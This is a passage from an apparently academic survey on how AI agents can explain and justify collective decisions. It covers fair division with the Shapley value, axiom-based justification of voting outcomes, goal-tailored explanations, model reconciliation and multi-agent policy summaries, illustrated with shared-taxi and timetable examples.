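Lee and colleagues tested this view more directly in a laboratory study of 71 people in 23 groups, who used Spliddit to divide goods. Their interface showed the fairness properties that the algorithm guarantees and a table of everyone's inputs and shares, and it let the group adjust the division together. Showing the properties did not by itself make the division seem fairer. The table raised perceived fairness in some cases and lowered it in others. Only the chance to adjust the division raised it consistently, partly because people realized that any division has limits and partly because they could adapt the division to their circumstances.

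According to the survey, people in this study thought the result was unfair when they saw only their own share and fair when they saw everyone's preferences and shares. Lee and colleagues are more cautious. They write that transparency lets people judge whether a standard is fair, and that seeing a standard they think is unfair won't make the process seem any fairer to them.

The wording of the question may also matter. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025), a study of seven fairness norms on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, measures perceived fairness by asking some participants whether their own share is acceptable and others whether they would swap it for someone else's. The first housemate in the $3 flat could find their share unacceptable and still not want to swap it.

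### Dividing joint earnings

Envy-freeness left the rent open because too many divisions satisfied it. The Shapley value, a rule for splitting what a group earns together, doesn't have this problem, because it is the only division that satisfies all four of these axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to everything the group earned.
- Symmetry: two people who always contribute the same get the same.
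- Null player: someone who never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the group plays two games, each person's share of the combined earnings is the sum of their shares in the two.

Let $v(S)$ be what a subgroup $S$ would earn by itself and $n$ the number of people. Person $i$ then receives

$$\mathrm{Sh}_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S) - v(S \setminus \{i\})\big)$$

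This is what $i$ adds on joining the group, averaged over all the orders in which people could join.

Nizri, Azaria and Hazon, in *Improving the Perception of Fairness in Shapley-Based Allocations*, use the example of three people, one with a right glove and two with a left glove each. A pair sells for $12 and a single glove is worthless. The owner of the right glove completes a pair whenever she doesn't join first. This happens in four of the six possible orders, so she gets $8. Each owner of a left glove completes a pair in only one order and gets $2. Any other split would violate at least one axiom, but many people would object to giving one owner four times as much as another, especially when a right glove alone is worth nothing.

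Their program, X-SHAP, leaves the axioms unstated and breaks the game into smaller games in which the fair division is obvious. In each of these, some people contribute nothing and the rest contribute equally. For the gloves, it works out like this:

| Smaller game | Right glove | First left glove | Second left glove |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right and first left gloves earn $12 together | $6 | $6 | $0 |
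| The right and second left gloves earn $12 together | $6 | $0 | $6 |
| All three together lose $12 | −$4 | −$4 | −$4 |
| Sum | $8 | $2 | $2 |

The third game corrects for counting two pairs when there is only one right glove. A user who thinks each row is fair, and accepts that fair shares can be added up, has a reason to accept the total.

Nizri and colleagues first checked that people find the Shapley division of such small games fair. They had 120 people rate divisions of two of these games on a scale from 1 to 7. The Shapley divisions received average ratings of 5.76 and 5.83, compared with 2.50 and 2.13 for divisions that rewarded only those who had contributed nothing. In the main study, 630 people each rated the Shapley division of two of six larger games. They saw X-SHAP's full explanation, the smaller games from that explanation without the text, a cruder breakdown in the same interface,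 a sentence about each person's largest contribution, Spliddit's general statement about the Shapley value, or no explanation.

Divisions with the full explanation averaged 5.32, close to the ratings for the simplest games and significantly above every alternative except X-SHAP's own games without text. The interface alone can't account for the higher ratings, since the cruder breakdown used it too. Spliddit's general statement did worse, which fits with what Lee and colleagues found when they only stated an algorithm's properties. People seem to need to see how a norm applies to their case.

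Ratings were lower for games that required negative rows, like the third one above. Nizri and colleagues prove that some games, including the glove game, can't be broken down without them. The number of rows also grows quickly, from as many as 7 for three people to as many as 1,023 for ten. The participants were judging a division among three strangers called a, b and c, and someone with a stake in the result, such as the owner of a left glove, might be harder to convince.

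Some people also don't accept the axioms. The survey cites experiments in which people gave something to group members who had contributed nothing, which violates the null player axiom. Explaining a result by deriving it from that axiom only shows these people that they disagree with the axiom.

### Deriving a decision from axioms

In voting, the axioms themselves can conflict. Boixel and Endriss (2020), in *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*, work with seven:

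| Axiom | What it requires of a voting rule |
|---|---|
| Anonymity | Swapping voters' ballots does not change the result |
| Neutrality | Swapping the options' names on all ballots swaps them in the result |
| Pareto | An option loses if every voter prefers the same other option to it |
| Condorcet | An option that beats every other in a majority vote between the two is the only winner |
| Reinforcement | If two separate groups have winners in common, those are the winners when the groups vote together |
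| Cancellation | If every comparison between two options is tied, all options win |
| Faithfulness | If only one person votes, her first choice wins |

No voting rule satisfies all of these axioms in general, since the Condorcet axiom conflicts with the usual, slightly stronger version of reinforcement. Boixel and Endriss therefore start from an outcome rather than a voting rule, and ask whether some set of axioms forces that outcome, given how people voted.

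In one of their examples, with names added here, Alice, Bob and Dana want an agent to choose a day for a weekly meeting. Alice and Bob both rank Monday first, Tuesday second and Wednesday last. Dana ranks the days in the reverse order. The agent chooses Monday, and Dana asks why. The agent can answer in three steps.

1. If only Alice voted, Monday would win, by faithfulness.
2. If only Bob and Dana voted, their opposite rankings would tie every pair of days, so all three days would win, by cancellation.
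3. Monday is the only day that wins in both groups, so it wins when everyone votes, by reinforcement.

Dana might have preferred Tuesday as a compromise, since it is nobody's last choice, and Boixel and Endriss agree that choosing it would not be unreasonable. To argue for it, she has to reject one of the three steps. The second looks the most vulnerable, because it treats Tuesday as no better than the two days that Bob and Dana disagree about most. Even if the justification doesn't persuade her, it is useful because she can see which principle she is disputing.

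Formally, a justification consists of a few general axioms, called the normative basis, and the specific instances of them that the argument uses. The instances must force the outcome, and every one of them must be needed to do so. At least one voting rule must satisfy all the axioms in the normative basis, because contradictory axioms would justify anything. Boixel and Endriss call the instances the "explanation", but this is a logical derivation and need not describe how the agent reached its decision.

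To find one, their program lists every possible set of votes by every possible group of these voters and writes each axiom as constraints on who wins in each case. It then adds a constraint that rules out the outcome to be justified. If the constraints contradict one another, the program looks for a minimal contradictory set that includes the added constraint. The other constraints in that set are the reasons no other outcome is possible. In Dana's case, they are the three steps above.

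Justifying outcomes this way takes a lot of computation. Three voters with three options give 342 cases, and four voters with four options give 390,624. Finding all the minimal justifications for one outcome with three voters took between 5 and 30 minutes. Nardi, Boixel and Endriss (2022), in *A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions*, describe a method that they consider fast enough for decisions of practical interest. Endriss (2022), in *Automated justification of collective decisions*, announced a public website where people could try small elections and rate the justifications.

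Boixel and Endriss also ran the earlier program on all 216 ways in which three people can rank three options. In 204 of them, one option beats both others in majority votes, so the Condorcet axiom justifies it in a single step. Even without that axiom, the program could justify the same winner in 168 of those cases, and it never found a justification for any other single winner. In the remaining 12, each option loses a majority vote to one of the others, and the program could justify only a three-way tie. These results are reassuring, but axioms mostly conflict in larger elections.

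### The same votes, two winners

*Justifying Social-Choice Mechanism Outcome for Improving Participant Satisfaction* (Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus, 2022) tested simpler justifications on people. Its program checks six features of a winner that different voting rules reward, such as the number of first-place votes or head-to-head wins. It discards any feature on which another candidate does better, measures the winner's lead on the others, and reports up to three of them.

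The 465 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, each saw how 29 voters, including themselves, had ranked three brands of cereal. The winner was always the participant's second or third choice. A second choice earned them twice the bonus of a third, and a first choice would have earned four times as much. About a third of the participants saw no explanation, a third saw the program's, and a third saw reasons that other people had written and voted most convincing. All then rated, from 1 to 5, how satisfied they were that the selection mechanism had produced this winner and whether it was rightfully elected.

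Both kinds of explanation significantly raised satisfaction and acceptance, closing 13% to 22% of the gap between the average rating without an explanation and a perfect 5. The effect was larger for people whose last choice had won. The program's explanations did about as well as the human ones, but only the program's significantly reduced the share of people who thought another cereal should have won.

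The researchers did not tell participants which voting rule had decided the election. They had picked the winners themselves, and for two of the four sets of votes they announced one winner to some participants and a different winner to others. The ballot totals for one of those sets are as follows.

| | Cereal X | Cereal Y | Cereal Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-place votes | 13 | 11 | 5 |
| Last-place votes | 11 | 8 | 10 |
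| Head-to-head wins | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Borda points (2 for each first place, 1 for each second) | 31 | 32 | 24 |

The program could display the reason for either result: X had the most first-place votes, or Y beat both rivals head to head and had the fewest last-place votes. Explanations did not increase satisfaction with X, probably because most people already expect the candidate with the most first-place votes to win. They greatly increased satisfaction with Y, where people needed a reason for the result.

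The study therefore supports the view but also shows its main weakness. Good reasons made people more willing to accept an unfamiliar but defensible winner. However, the program had reasons ready for either cereal, and it left out whatever counted against the one it announced. A few of the human-written reasons were worse, because they relied on features on which the winner was not ahead.

The voting and payoff studies both used hypothetical decisions made without a real group, and direct replications of them are hard to find. The interviews in *AI and Collective Decisions* are closer to real participation, but they don't measure how much a particular justification changes people's judgement.

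### Fixing the rule in advance

If incompatible rules can each justify a decision, an agent can decide first and look for a rule afterwards. In the shared taxi, it could justify making Bob wait 12 minutes on Tuesday by saying that this keeps the total delay low, and justify making him wait again on Wednesday, in a different situation, by saying that this keeps the longest delay short. Both rules are respectable, but Bob would be right to suspect that the agent was choosing the rule to suit the result.

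The natural defence is to fix the rule and publish it before anybody knows whom it will favour. Boixel and Endriss prove that the same normative basis can't justify two different outcomes for the same votes. Some voting rule must satisfy every axiom in the basis, and that rule gives only one outcome for those votes, so one justification can't force Monday while another forces Tuesday. An agent that wants to justify a different outcome therefore has to change its axioms, and people can notice the change if the axioms are public.

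One proposal is for a group that can't agree on a voting rule to rank sets of axioms instead, from most to least convincing. For each decision, the agent would go down the list and choose the outcome justified by the first set that settles the vote. At least one set has to be able to settle every possible vote. The justification is then faithful, because the agent reaches its decision by finding that justification.

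Publishing a rule in advance lets people dispute whether it is fair before Bob knows whether he will be the one who waits. It also lets an auditor check whether the rule was followed. These seem to be the strongest arguments for the view, and they apply to the taxi as much as to elections. The taxi service could announce that it minimises total delay and breaks ties in favour of whoever waited longest last time.

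This approach requires an agent that follows the rule. The language models that Yang and colleagues tested often strayed from fixed priorities, so an operator may have to have a conventional program make the decision and use the model only to explain it. Users also need a way to check the result. Boixel and Endriss imagine a professional society that publishes all its ballots without names, but in a group of three, Alice could easily work out which ballot was Dana's. People who know the rule may also misreport their preferences to exploit it.

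A fixed rule is also hard to reconcile with the laboratory study of goods division, where people found the results fairer once they could change them together. The rule would have to define who may change a decision and when, for instance by letting the passengers reorder the stops if they all agree. Without such a provision, the agent would have to refuse a change that every passenger wanted.

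## The view that explanations should be fitted to each user's goal

The third view is that an explanation can be good only for a particular purpose, so the agent should find out what the recipient wants it for and give one that suits that purpose, called a goal-conditioned explanation. Bob, the dispatcher and an auditor may want the reason for a decision for different purposes, but a published rule gives everyone the same reason.

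A short formula captures the idea. Let $E$ be the set of true explanations that the agent could give, $g$ the recipient's explanatory goal, and $b$ what the recipient already believes. $V(e,g,b)$ measures how much the explanation $e$ would help someone with that goal and those beliefs. The agent is rarely certain of either, so it chooses the explanation with the highest expected value:

$$e^* = \arg\max_{e \in E} \; \sum_{g,\,b} P(g,b)\,V(e,g,b)$$

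To apply this, the agent needs a record of how it made the decision, because otherwise it can't tell which explanations are true. It also needs estimates of the recipient's goal and beliefs, and a way to measure $V$. Kraus and colleagues in effect set $V$ to satisfaction with the decision, whatever the goal. On this view, $V$ should depend on whether the explanation lets people do what they wanted with it.

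Suppose Bob asks about his ride, and the agent estimates a 70% chance that he is planning his morning and a 30% chance that he is checking whether it treated him fairly. His arrival time is worth 10 points to him if he is planning and nothing if he is checking fairness. A comparison of his 5 minutes with Alice's 15 is worth 2 points if he is planning and 10 if he is checking fairness. The arrival time has an expected value of 7 and the comparison 4.4, so the agent sends the arrival time. It would send the comparison if the chance that he is planning fell below 56%. If the agent asked Bob what he wanted to know, it could always give him the explanation worth 10, so asking is worthwhile if the annoyance of being asked takes away less than 3 points. The agent could also send both explanations, since they are short. It only needs to choose when the full set of explanations is more than the user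 would read.

### Seven goals that overlap

If different goals call for different explanations, an explanation written for one goal should serve that goal better than explanations written for other goals. Balog and Radlinski tested this on film recommendations in *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality* (2020), using seven goals from earlier research.

They asked 240 people which films they liked and disliked. Crowd workers then picked films for these people from lists of 20 and wrote a short explanation of each choice with one of the seven goals in mind. Other workers voted for the best explanations, and 107 of the original participants rated the winners on all seven goals from 1 to 4. They also rated a neutral synopsis from a search engine. These are the average ratings from participants who saw one film at a time:

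| Goal | What the explanation should do | Written for this goal | Best result for another goal's explanations | Neutral synopsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Help users make good decisions | 3.12 | 3.07 | 3.16 |
| Efficiency | Help users decide faster | 2.98 | 3.20 | 3.05 |
| Persuasiveness | Convince users to try or buy | 2.86 | 3.27 | 3.12 |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more enjoyable to use | 2.95 | 3.07 | 3.00 |
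| Scrutability | Let users tell the system it is wrong | 2.77 | 3.15 | 2.98 |
| Transparency | Explain how the system works | 3.20 | 3.37 | 2.76 |
| Trust | Increase users' confidence in the system | 2.76 | 3.25 | 3.24 |

Only the explanations written for effectiveness, which were meant to help people decide well, scored higher than all the others on their own goal. They were also more persuasive than the explanations written to persuade. Many of these differences are too small to be reliable with about 30 ratings per group, but the explanations written for trust and for scrutability scored significantly lower on their own goals than the best ones.

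Ratings for five of the seven goals (persuasiveness, trust, satisfaction, effectiveness and efficiency) also tended to rise and fall together. Ratings for transparency and scrutability were not closely related to those five or to each other. The synopsis did about as well as the best explanations except on transparency, presumably because it described the film without giving a reason for picking it.

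This counts somewhat against the view, because it suggests one well-written message could serve most goals. But the two distinct goals, transparency and scrutability, are important. Bob needs them if he wants to check or contest a decision, and a message that serves the other five may not let him do either. None of the seven goals concerns how the agent treated other people, since a film recommendation affects only one person.

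It is also hard to draw firm conclusions from the study. Each explanation came with its own film, and people gave much higher ratings to explanations of films that appealed to them, so some differences in the ratings may come from the films. When participants saw three films at once, almost all the significant differences disappeared. The ratings also record people's impressions, and nobody tested whether an explanation rated as one that "helps me to decide faster" saved any time.

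### Learning which method to use

An agent might learn by trial and error which explanations serve which goals. *Goal-Conditioned Recommendations of AI Explanations* (Bandyopadhyay, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) treats the choice between explanation methods as a goal-conditioned reinforcement learning problem. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually adopts a policy that brings more reward. The goal-conditioned version includes the goal in the program's input, so one policy can choose different actions for different goals.

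Here the actions are methods such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. SHAP divides the prediction among the features the way the Shapley value divides a group's earnings among its members. LIME makes small changes to the input, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple linear model that holds only for similar inputs.

The test was a simulation with two goals, both of which involved training a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on different data. An existing recommendation program chose from a list of simulated documents whose scores represented the goals. The simulation shows one way to set up the problem, but no users took part, so it provides little evidence of whether the program would choose well for people. It would also be hard to find a suitable reward for a goal like Bob's, because someone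 would have to check whether each explanation had helped a passenger judge the fairness of a ride. A program that learned from passengers' ratings instead would probably learn to choose whatever explanations pleased them.

### Showing what the agent gave up

If an agent shows users the trade-offs and lets them apply their own priorities, it doesn't need to guess what those priorities are. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) presents a method for this. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a standard model of choices whose results are partly random.

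Their example is a robot that delivers packages in a building. It should arrive quickly, avoid collisions, and stay out of private areas. The planner gives each of these qualities a weight and picks the policy $\pi$ with the lowest total cost,

$$C(\pi) = \sum_i k_i\,Q_i(\pi)$$

where $Q_i$ is the expected amount of travel time, collisions or intrusion, and $k_i$ is its weight. To explain the result, the planner goes through the qualities one at a time. It requires an improvement in that quality and finds the best policy that meets the requirement. If there is one, the explanation lists what the user would gain and lose by switching. For example, another route might be 5 minutes shorter but raise the expected number of collisions by 0.4, and the robot would add that the time saved is not worth the extra risk. If a quality can't improve, the explanation says so.

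Very small improvements produce alternatives that hardly differ from the plan, so the developer has to choose how large an improvement to request. Intrusion has no natural unit, so the planner counts places, such as five where the robot disturbs nobody and two where it is somewhat intrusive.

CMAoE, the method that explained why Alice's bed was not in the storage room, needs a user to ask about a particular property. Sukkerd's planner chooses the comparisons itself and keeps the qualities separate, so a user can disagree with the weights. It was built for a single user, but it could treat each passenger's delay as a quality. Bob would then learn that he could arrive 5 minutes earlier if Alice arrived 15 minutes later, and he could judge that exchange for himself. With several hundred passengers, the agent would have to leave out most of the comparisons.

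Sukkerd and colleagues tested the method on 99 people recruited online. Each participant received a list of prices, such as $1 per second of travel, and judged whether the robot's plan was the best available at those prices. In half the scenarios, the robot had used different weights, so its plan was not the best. Everyone saw a map, the plan, and its expected time, collisions and intrusion. Half the participants also saw one to three alternative plans with their gains and losses.

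The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). Sukkerd and colleagues describe participants as 3.8 times more likely to be correct, but the probability rose by a smaller factor than the odds. Under their statistical model, a typical participant's chance of a correct answer rose from about 68% to 89% when the plan matched the prices, and from about 44% to 75% when it did not. Participants' confidence rose by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4, a medium effect of 0.43 standard deviations.

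Participants did worse on the plans that didn't match their prices but were just as confident about them. A user who sees only the chosen plan may therefore not notice that the agent has the wrong priorities, and may have little doubt about the plan.

This is stronger evidence than ratings of how helpful an explanation seems, because the judgements had right answers. But the task favoured the explanations, because participants who saw the alternatives could add up the price of each one, while the others had to find better routes on the map. Participants also used prices the researchers had assigned. Few people know how many seconds of their time a collision is worth, so real users might find the same comparison harder to use.

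### Supplying the missing facts

Users sometimes object to a decision because they don't know a relevant fact. Bob may think the taxi is taking a silly route because he hasn't heard that a bridge is closed. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) describe model reconciliation, in which the agent compares its own model of the task with the user's and supplies the facts that make its plan look sensible.

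Let $M_u$ be the user's picture, $\mathcal{E}$ a set of corrections to it, and $C(\pi, M)$ the cost of plan $\pi$ according to a model $M$. The corrections explain the plan if

$$C(\pi,\, M_u + \mathcal{E}) = \min_{\pi'} C(\pi',\, M_u + \mathcal{E})$$

so that the user, once corrected, can't think of a better plan. The agent searches for the smallest set that meets this condition. It starts from the user's picture, changes one fact at a time, and checks after each change whether its plan is now the best.

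For example, a warehouse robot called Fetch has to carry a block to another location. It picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves, and puts the block down. A user who doesn't know that the robot may topple over with its arm out would plan the task without tucking in the arm. The agent only needs to tell this user that the robot must tuck in its arm before it moves. The agent may know many other things that the user doesn't, but it can leave out those that wouldn't change how the user judges this plan.

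In one study that Sreedharan and colleagues describe, participants judged a simulated robot's routes and could ask for facts missing from their map. Most correctly identified which routes were possible and which were best. In another study, participants explained a route to someone with a different map. When the researchers asked them to say as little as possible, most gave the same minimal explanations that the method computes.

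Model reconciliation adapts to what users believe but assumes that they all have the same goal, to see why the plan is the best one. It can therefore leave a false belief uncorrected when that belief happens to favour the plan. Suppose the taxi avoids a tunnel because the tunnel is closed, but Bob thinks the tunnel is open and charges a $50 toll. The route already makes sense to him, so the smallest explanation is to say nothing. That is fine if he only wants reassurance, but if he plans to drive to work himself tomorrow, he needs to know that the tunnel is closed.

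*On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) lists other assumptions behind the method, including that the agent's model is correct. If the agent had an old timetable for Alice, it would tell Bob that his accurate belief about when her class starts is wrong. The agent should therefore present its facts as claims that Bob can dispute.

### One message or several

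When several people need an explanation, the agent can write to each separately or look for one message that works for everyone. Suppose the taxi takes a ring road because two faster routes, a bridge and a tunnel, are closed. Bob knows the bridge is closed, so he expects to go through the tunnel, while Alice knows the tunnel is closed and expects to cross the bridge.

| Passenger | Already knows | Separate message | One message for everyone |
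|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | The bridge is closed | The tunnel is closed | The bridge and the tunnel are closed |
| Alice | The tunnel is closed | The bridge is closed | The bridge and the tunnel are closed |

The separate messages are shorter, but they work only if the agent knows what each person has already heard. If it swapped them, Bob and Alice would each read something they already knew and still think the ring road was a mistake. The joint message would also work for Dana, who knows nothing about either closure, but Bob and Alice would each read one fact they already knew.

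Sreedharan and colleagues call an explanation "conformant" if it works for every set of beliefs that the users might have. The same method applies to several users and to a single user whose beliefs the agent doesn't know. In their example, a rescue robot is unsure what its commander believes about four facts about a damaged building. With two possibilities for each fact, the commander could have any of 16 sets of beliefs. A message with three corrections works for all 16, although the commander already knew one of the three facts.

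The number of possible pictures doubles with every uncertain point, but the agent only has to check the most permissive one, in which every uncertain point makes the task easier, and the strictest one. If the plan is the best in the permissive picture and still works in the strict one, it is the best in all the others too. Any rival plan that works in another picture would also work in the permissive one, where the agent has already ruled out any better plan.

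The agent can also ask questions before it explains, such as whether Bob has heard about the tunnel, and then tell him only what he is missing. Sreedharan and colleagues call this a conditional explanation and warn that it can amount to lying by omission, because the agent uses what it learns about someone's ignorance to say less. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) points out that an agent that starts with a set of possibilities for what a user believes may have to ask many questions or give a lot of information. It proposes that the agent instead learn to predict how an explanation will affect people, without reconstructing their beliefs.

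### Quizzing the user first

People who work with an agent regularly may need to know its policy so that they can predict its behaviour. A policy summary can help by showing them examples of what the agent does, but examples that correct one person's mistake may show another person nothing new. Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024), in *PPS*, choose the examples for each user after a short quiz.

Their software starts with a list of policies that the user might believe the robot follows. In one task, a rescue robot puts out a fire, clears debris, delivers a first-aid kit and collects medicine, always in a fixed order. These four jobs can be ordered in 24 ways, so there are 24 candidate policies. The software shows the user situations, asks what the robot will do next, and uses the answers to estimate how strongly the user believes in each candidate. It then picks the examples that should most increase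 the user's belief in the real policy. It also allows for the chance that the user misunderstands an example, based on how many quiz questions they have answered correctly so far.

The researchers tested the software on 30 people at their university. Participants first learned how a robot behaved, then heard that an update might have changed its behaviour, and saw six examples of the new policy. All participants took quizzes, but only one of the two groups received examples chosen based on their answers. On questions about the robot's priorities, that group scored 86.15% in a navigation task, compared with 70.77% for the other group. In a rescue task, the scores were 88.46% and 76.92%.

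These results are encouraging, especially because the researchers tested understanding and gave both groups the same number of examples. But each group had only 15 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. All participants also had the same goal, to predict the robot, so the study supports adapting explanations to users' beliefs more directly than it supports adapting them to users' goals.

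### Planning for different audiences

Designers can instead decide in advance what each kind of user will need. In *Persona-Based Requirements Engineering for Explainable Multi-Agent Educational Systems*, Zheng, Turner and colleagues (2026) do this for a program in which medical students practise on a simulated patient. They write each need as a short statement of who wants to understand which decision, and why. In one, a student wants to understand why an agent ruled out a diagnosis so that she can improve her reasoning. In another, a teacher wants to know what criteria a different agent uses to assess students so that he can guide them better.

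Each statement then becomes a requirement that developers can test. For the student, the program has to show which symptoms and test results influenced the diagnosis most. For the teacher, it has to log the assessment agent's feedback and what prompted it. The "personas" in the title describe the AI agents as well as the people. For instance, the simulated patient's persona specifies that the patient should not reveal the diagnosis too early, since explaining everything at once would spoil the exercise.

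There is little evidence that this helps. According to the abstract, more than 78% of students reported better clinical reasoning, but in the survey of 42 students, 78.57% was the share who agreed that the program fitted the aims of their course. The study did not compare the program with a version without the personas. The approach also assigns goals by role, but a student who wants to dispute her grade has the goal that the designers gave to the teacher.

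Language models make it easy to write a different version of an explanation for each audience. *Who Are You Explaining To?* uses separate agents to plan an explanation for a particular audience, write it, and check it against the evidence. If the explanation fails the check, it goes back for a limited number of revisions. *PONTE* (2026) limits the language model to translating the output of established explanation methods, so that the model can't make up its own account of a decision. This restriction seems sensible, because a fluent explanation that suits its audience can still be false.

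Researchers still know little about how well such systems work. *PONTE* describes methods of personalising explanations as largely experimental, and *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) finds that earlier studies mostly measured how clear, convincing or easy to use the texts were. In one such study, the 56 participants preferred a language model's explanations to LIME's on several of these measures but were not asked whether they felt they understood more.

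In *XAI-Arena* (2026), language models rated explanations while playing different roles, such as an end user or a developer. The role accounted for about 71% of the variation in ratings of simplicity but only 7% for faithfulness. This is roughly as it should be, because the audience affects how simple a text seems but not whether it is true. Because all the raters were language models, the result may only reflect how these models simulate an end user.

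### When the agent guesses wrong

An agent that tailors its explanations will sometimes misjudge the user. Before their main study, Qian and colleagues described a robot's policy to 33 people online and checked whether the software could identify that policy from their answers to 12 questions. It found the exact policy for 12 people in the rescue task but only 2 in the navigation task. For another 7 people in the rescue task and 12 in the navigation task, it found a policy that agreed with the right one in about 96% of situations. Participants often gave answers that contradicted the description, which probably explains some of the misses, but an agent will also have to deal with users who don't absorb what they read.

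What a user wants an explanation for is probably harder to infer than what the user believes about a robot. A quiz can test what Bob expects the taxi to do, but nothing about his ride shows whether he wants to plan his morning or make a complaint. His goal may also change as he reads the explanation. He might ask only for his arrival time, see that he will be late, and then want to know why Alice gets out first.

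Some wrong guesses are easy to correct. If Bob wanted his arrival time and got a comparison with Alice's delay, he would notice and ask again. But if the service ranked passengers by fare and sent him only an arrival time, he might never learn that there was something to object to. The agent should therefore be much more careful about omitting what people need to contest a decision than about omitting other details. It could include a link to the reasons in every message or let users choose from a short list of questions. Both options are easy to provide and depend less on the operator's assumptions about what passengers want to know.

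### When users compare notes

Bob and Alice may also talk to each other. If the agent had sent them separate messages about the ring road, Bob would say the tunnel was the problem and Alice would say it was the bridge. Both messages would be true, but Bob and Alice could reasonably suspect that the agent had made up a reason for each of them. The same can happen to people with identical beliefs. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that a plan may have several smallest explanations, and that people value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory.

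Two true explanations can undermine each other. Suppose one user of the Fetch robot has learned that it must tuck in its arm before moving, and accepts the plan. A colleague then mentions that it must also lower its torso. The first user doesn't know that tucking in the arm lowers the torso automatically, so the plan seems to them to be missing a step.

Sreedharan and colleagues have a remedy for this, although they don't present it as a way to deal with users who compare explanations. An explanation is "monotonic" if no further true fact about the agent's model can make the plan look wrong again. For Fetch, the shortest monotonic explanation has two parts: the robot must lower its torso before it moves, and tucking in its arm lowers the torso. Monotonic explanations are never shorter than the smallest sufficient ones and are often longer. They may also require the agent to disclose more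 about other people than it should.

A simpler approach would be to give everyone the same core explanation and tailor only what comes after it. The core would state what the agent decided and the main reason. Bob and Alice would both read that the bridge and the tunnel are closed. Bob could then get his new arrival time, and Alice could find out whether she will still make her class.

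## The view that users should see the agent's behaviour and question it themselves

The fourth view is that all users should see the same picture of the agent's behaviour and ask their own questions about it. This avoids two problems with tailored explanations. The agent has to guess what each user wants, and users who compare its messages may find that they differ. With a shared picture, Bob could look up his arrival time on Monday and check for favouritism on Tuesday without the agent having to work out which he wanted.

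Someone still has to decide what the picture shows and which questions the software can answer. But they decide this once for all users, so an outsider can check the choice more easily.

Kraus and colleagues suggested both parts of this approach. They thought charts could present a lot of information compactly, and that users could steer the system towards a good explanation by asking questions and voicing concerns. At the time, they knew of a few models for such dialogues but no working system.

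### A timetable in colour

Their chart shows the timetable of the two teachers, Alice and Bob. Preferred hours are green, possible hours yellow and impossible hours red, and stars mark who teaches when. The table below gives the same information in words.

| Hours | Alice | Bob | Who teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 9 am | Possible | Impossible | Alice |
| 9 to 10 am | Possible | Possible | Alice |
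| 10 am to noon | Preferred | Preferred | Alice |
| Noon to 2 pm | Preferred | Preferred | Bob |
| 2 to 3 pm | Impossible | Preferred | Bob |
| 3 to 4 pm | Impossible | Possible | Bob |

Bob can see straight away that he works until 4 pm because Alice can't teach after 2 pm. Alice can likewise see why she starts at 8. Both can also count how many of their hours fall in the time they prefer, which is two of Alice's four hours and three of Bob's.

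That count might lead Alice to look for a better timetable. If she gave Bob her 9 am hour and took his noon hour, she would have three preferred hours and he would have two. The swap would leave gaps in both teachers' days, which the school may not allow, but the chart doesn't show the school's rules, only the teachers' preferences. It also omits the agent's objective function. Every timetable that fills all eight hours contains exactly five preferred hours, so an agent that only counted those could not choose between timetables, and Alice can't tell how the agent chose this one.

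Kraus and colleagues ask whether such a chart is enough of an explanation but don't answer. It seems to be enough for Bob. Alice wants to know why she can't have a different timetable, so she needs some way to ask. The chart also shows each teacher the other's limits, which not everyone would want to share.

### Summarising what several robots do

The timetable is easy to read because it covers two people and one day. For agents that act repeatedly, a policy summary has to condense far more. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) presents one for groups of agents that learn together by trial and error. In its example, a drone and two ground vehicles work in a disaster area. Rescuing the victim takes the drone and one ground vehicle, and removing an obstacle takes both ground vehicles. Any of the three can put out a fire, but the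 obstacle and a wall block the way to it.

The robots' full policy covers every combination of their exact positions, which is far too much to read. The software simplifies this by describing each robot's situation with six yes-or-no features, which show whether the robot has detected each of the three tasks and whether it has completed each one. Situations with the same features count as a single state. The software records the robots' behaviour and counts how often each combination of actions leads from one state to another. The resulting graph has 63 states and 577 transitions.

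That is still too complicated for most people, so the software looks for the likeliest path from the start to the end of the mission. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities $p_t$ of its steps, and the path with the largest product is also the one with the smallest sum of $-\log p_t$. The software can therefore treat $-\log p_t$ as the length of a step and use a standard method for finding the shortest route. From the result, it keeps only the moments at which a robot completes a task:

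| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Rescues the victim | | Puts out the fire |
| Ground vehicle 1 | | Removes the obstacle | |
| Ground vehicle 2 | Rescues the victim | Removes the obstacle | |

Anyone can see from the chart who works with whom and in what order, but it doesn't show how often the robots follow this sequence. The most likely path has eight states and so seven steps. If each step had a probability of 80%, the robots would follow the whole path only about 21% of the time. A user with a complaint probably cares most about the other 79% of cases.

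Users can ask more specific questions in three forms: when certain robots do something, why they don't do it in a given situation, and what they do under certain conditions. To answer "When does the drone rescue the victim?", the software separates the states in which the drone does so from the rest and finds the shortest combination of features that distinguishes them. It then uses a template to turn that combination into a sentence.

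An older method for single robots gave poor answers when Boggess and colleagues applied it to a group. One answer was that the drone rescues the victim when it detects the victim and the first ground vehicle either does not detect the fire or does not detect the obstacle. The fire and the obstacle are irrelevant, and the answer omits that a ground vehicle has to help. The researchers added a filter that uses prior knowledge about which robots, features and joint actions each task involves. With the filter, the answer is that the drone and a ground vehicle must both have detected the victim. The software also failed to answer "when" and "why not" questions within an hour without the filter in the largest test in each of three settings, whereas every answer took less than four seconds with it, even for 19 robots.

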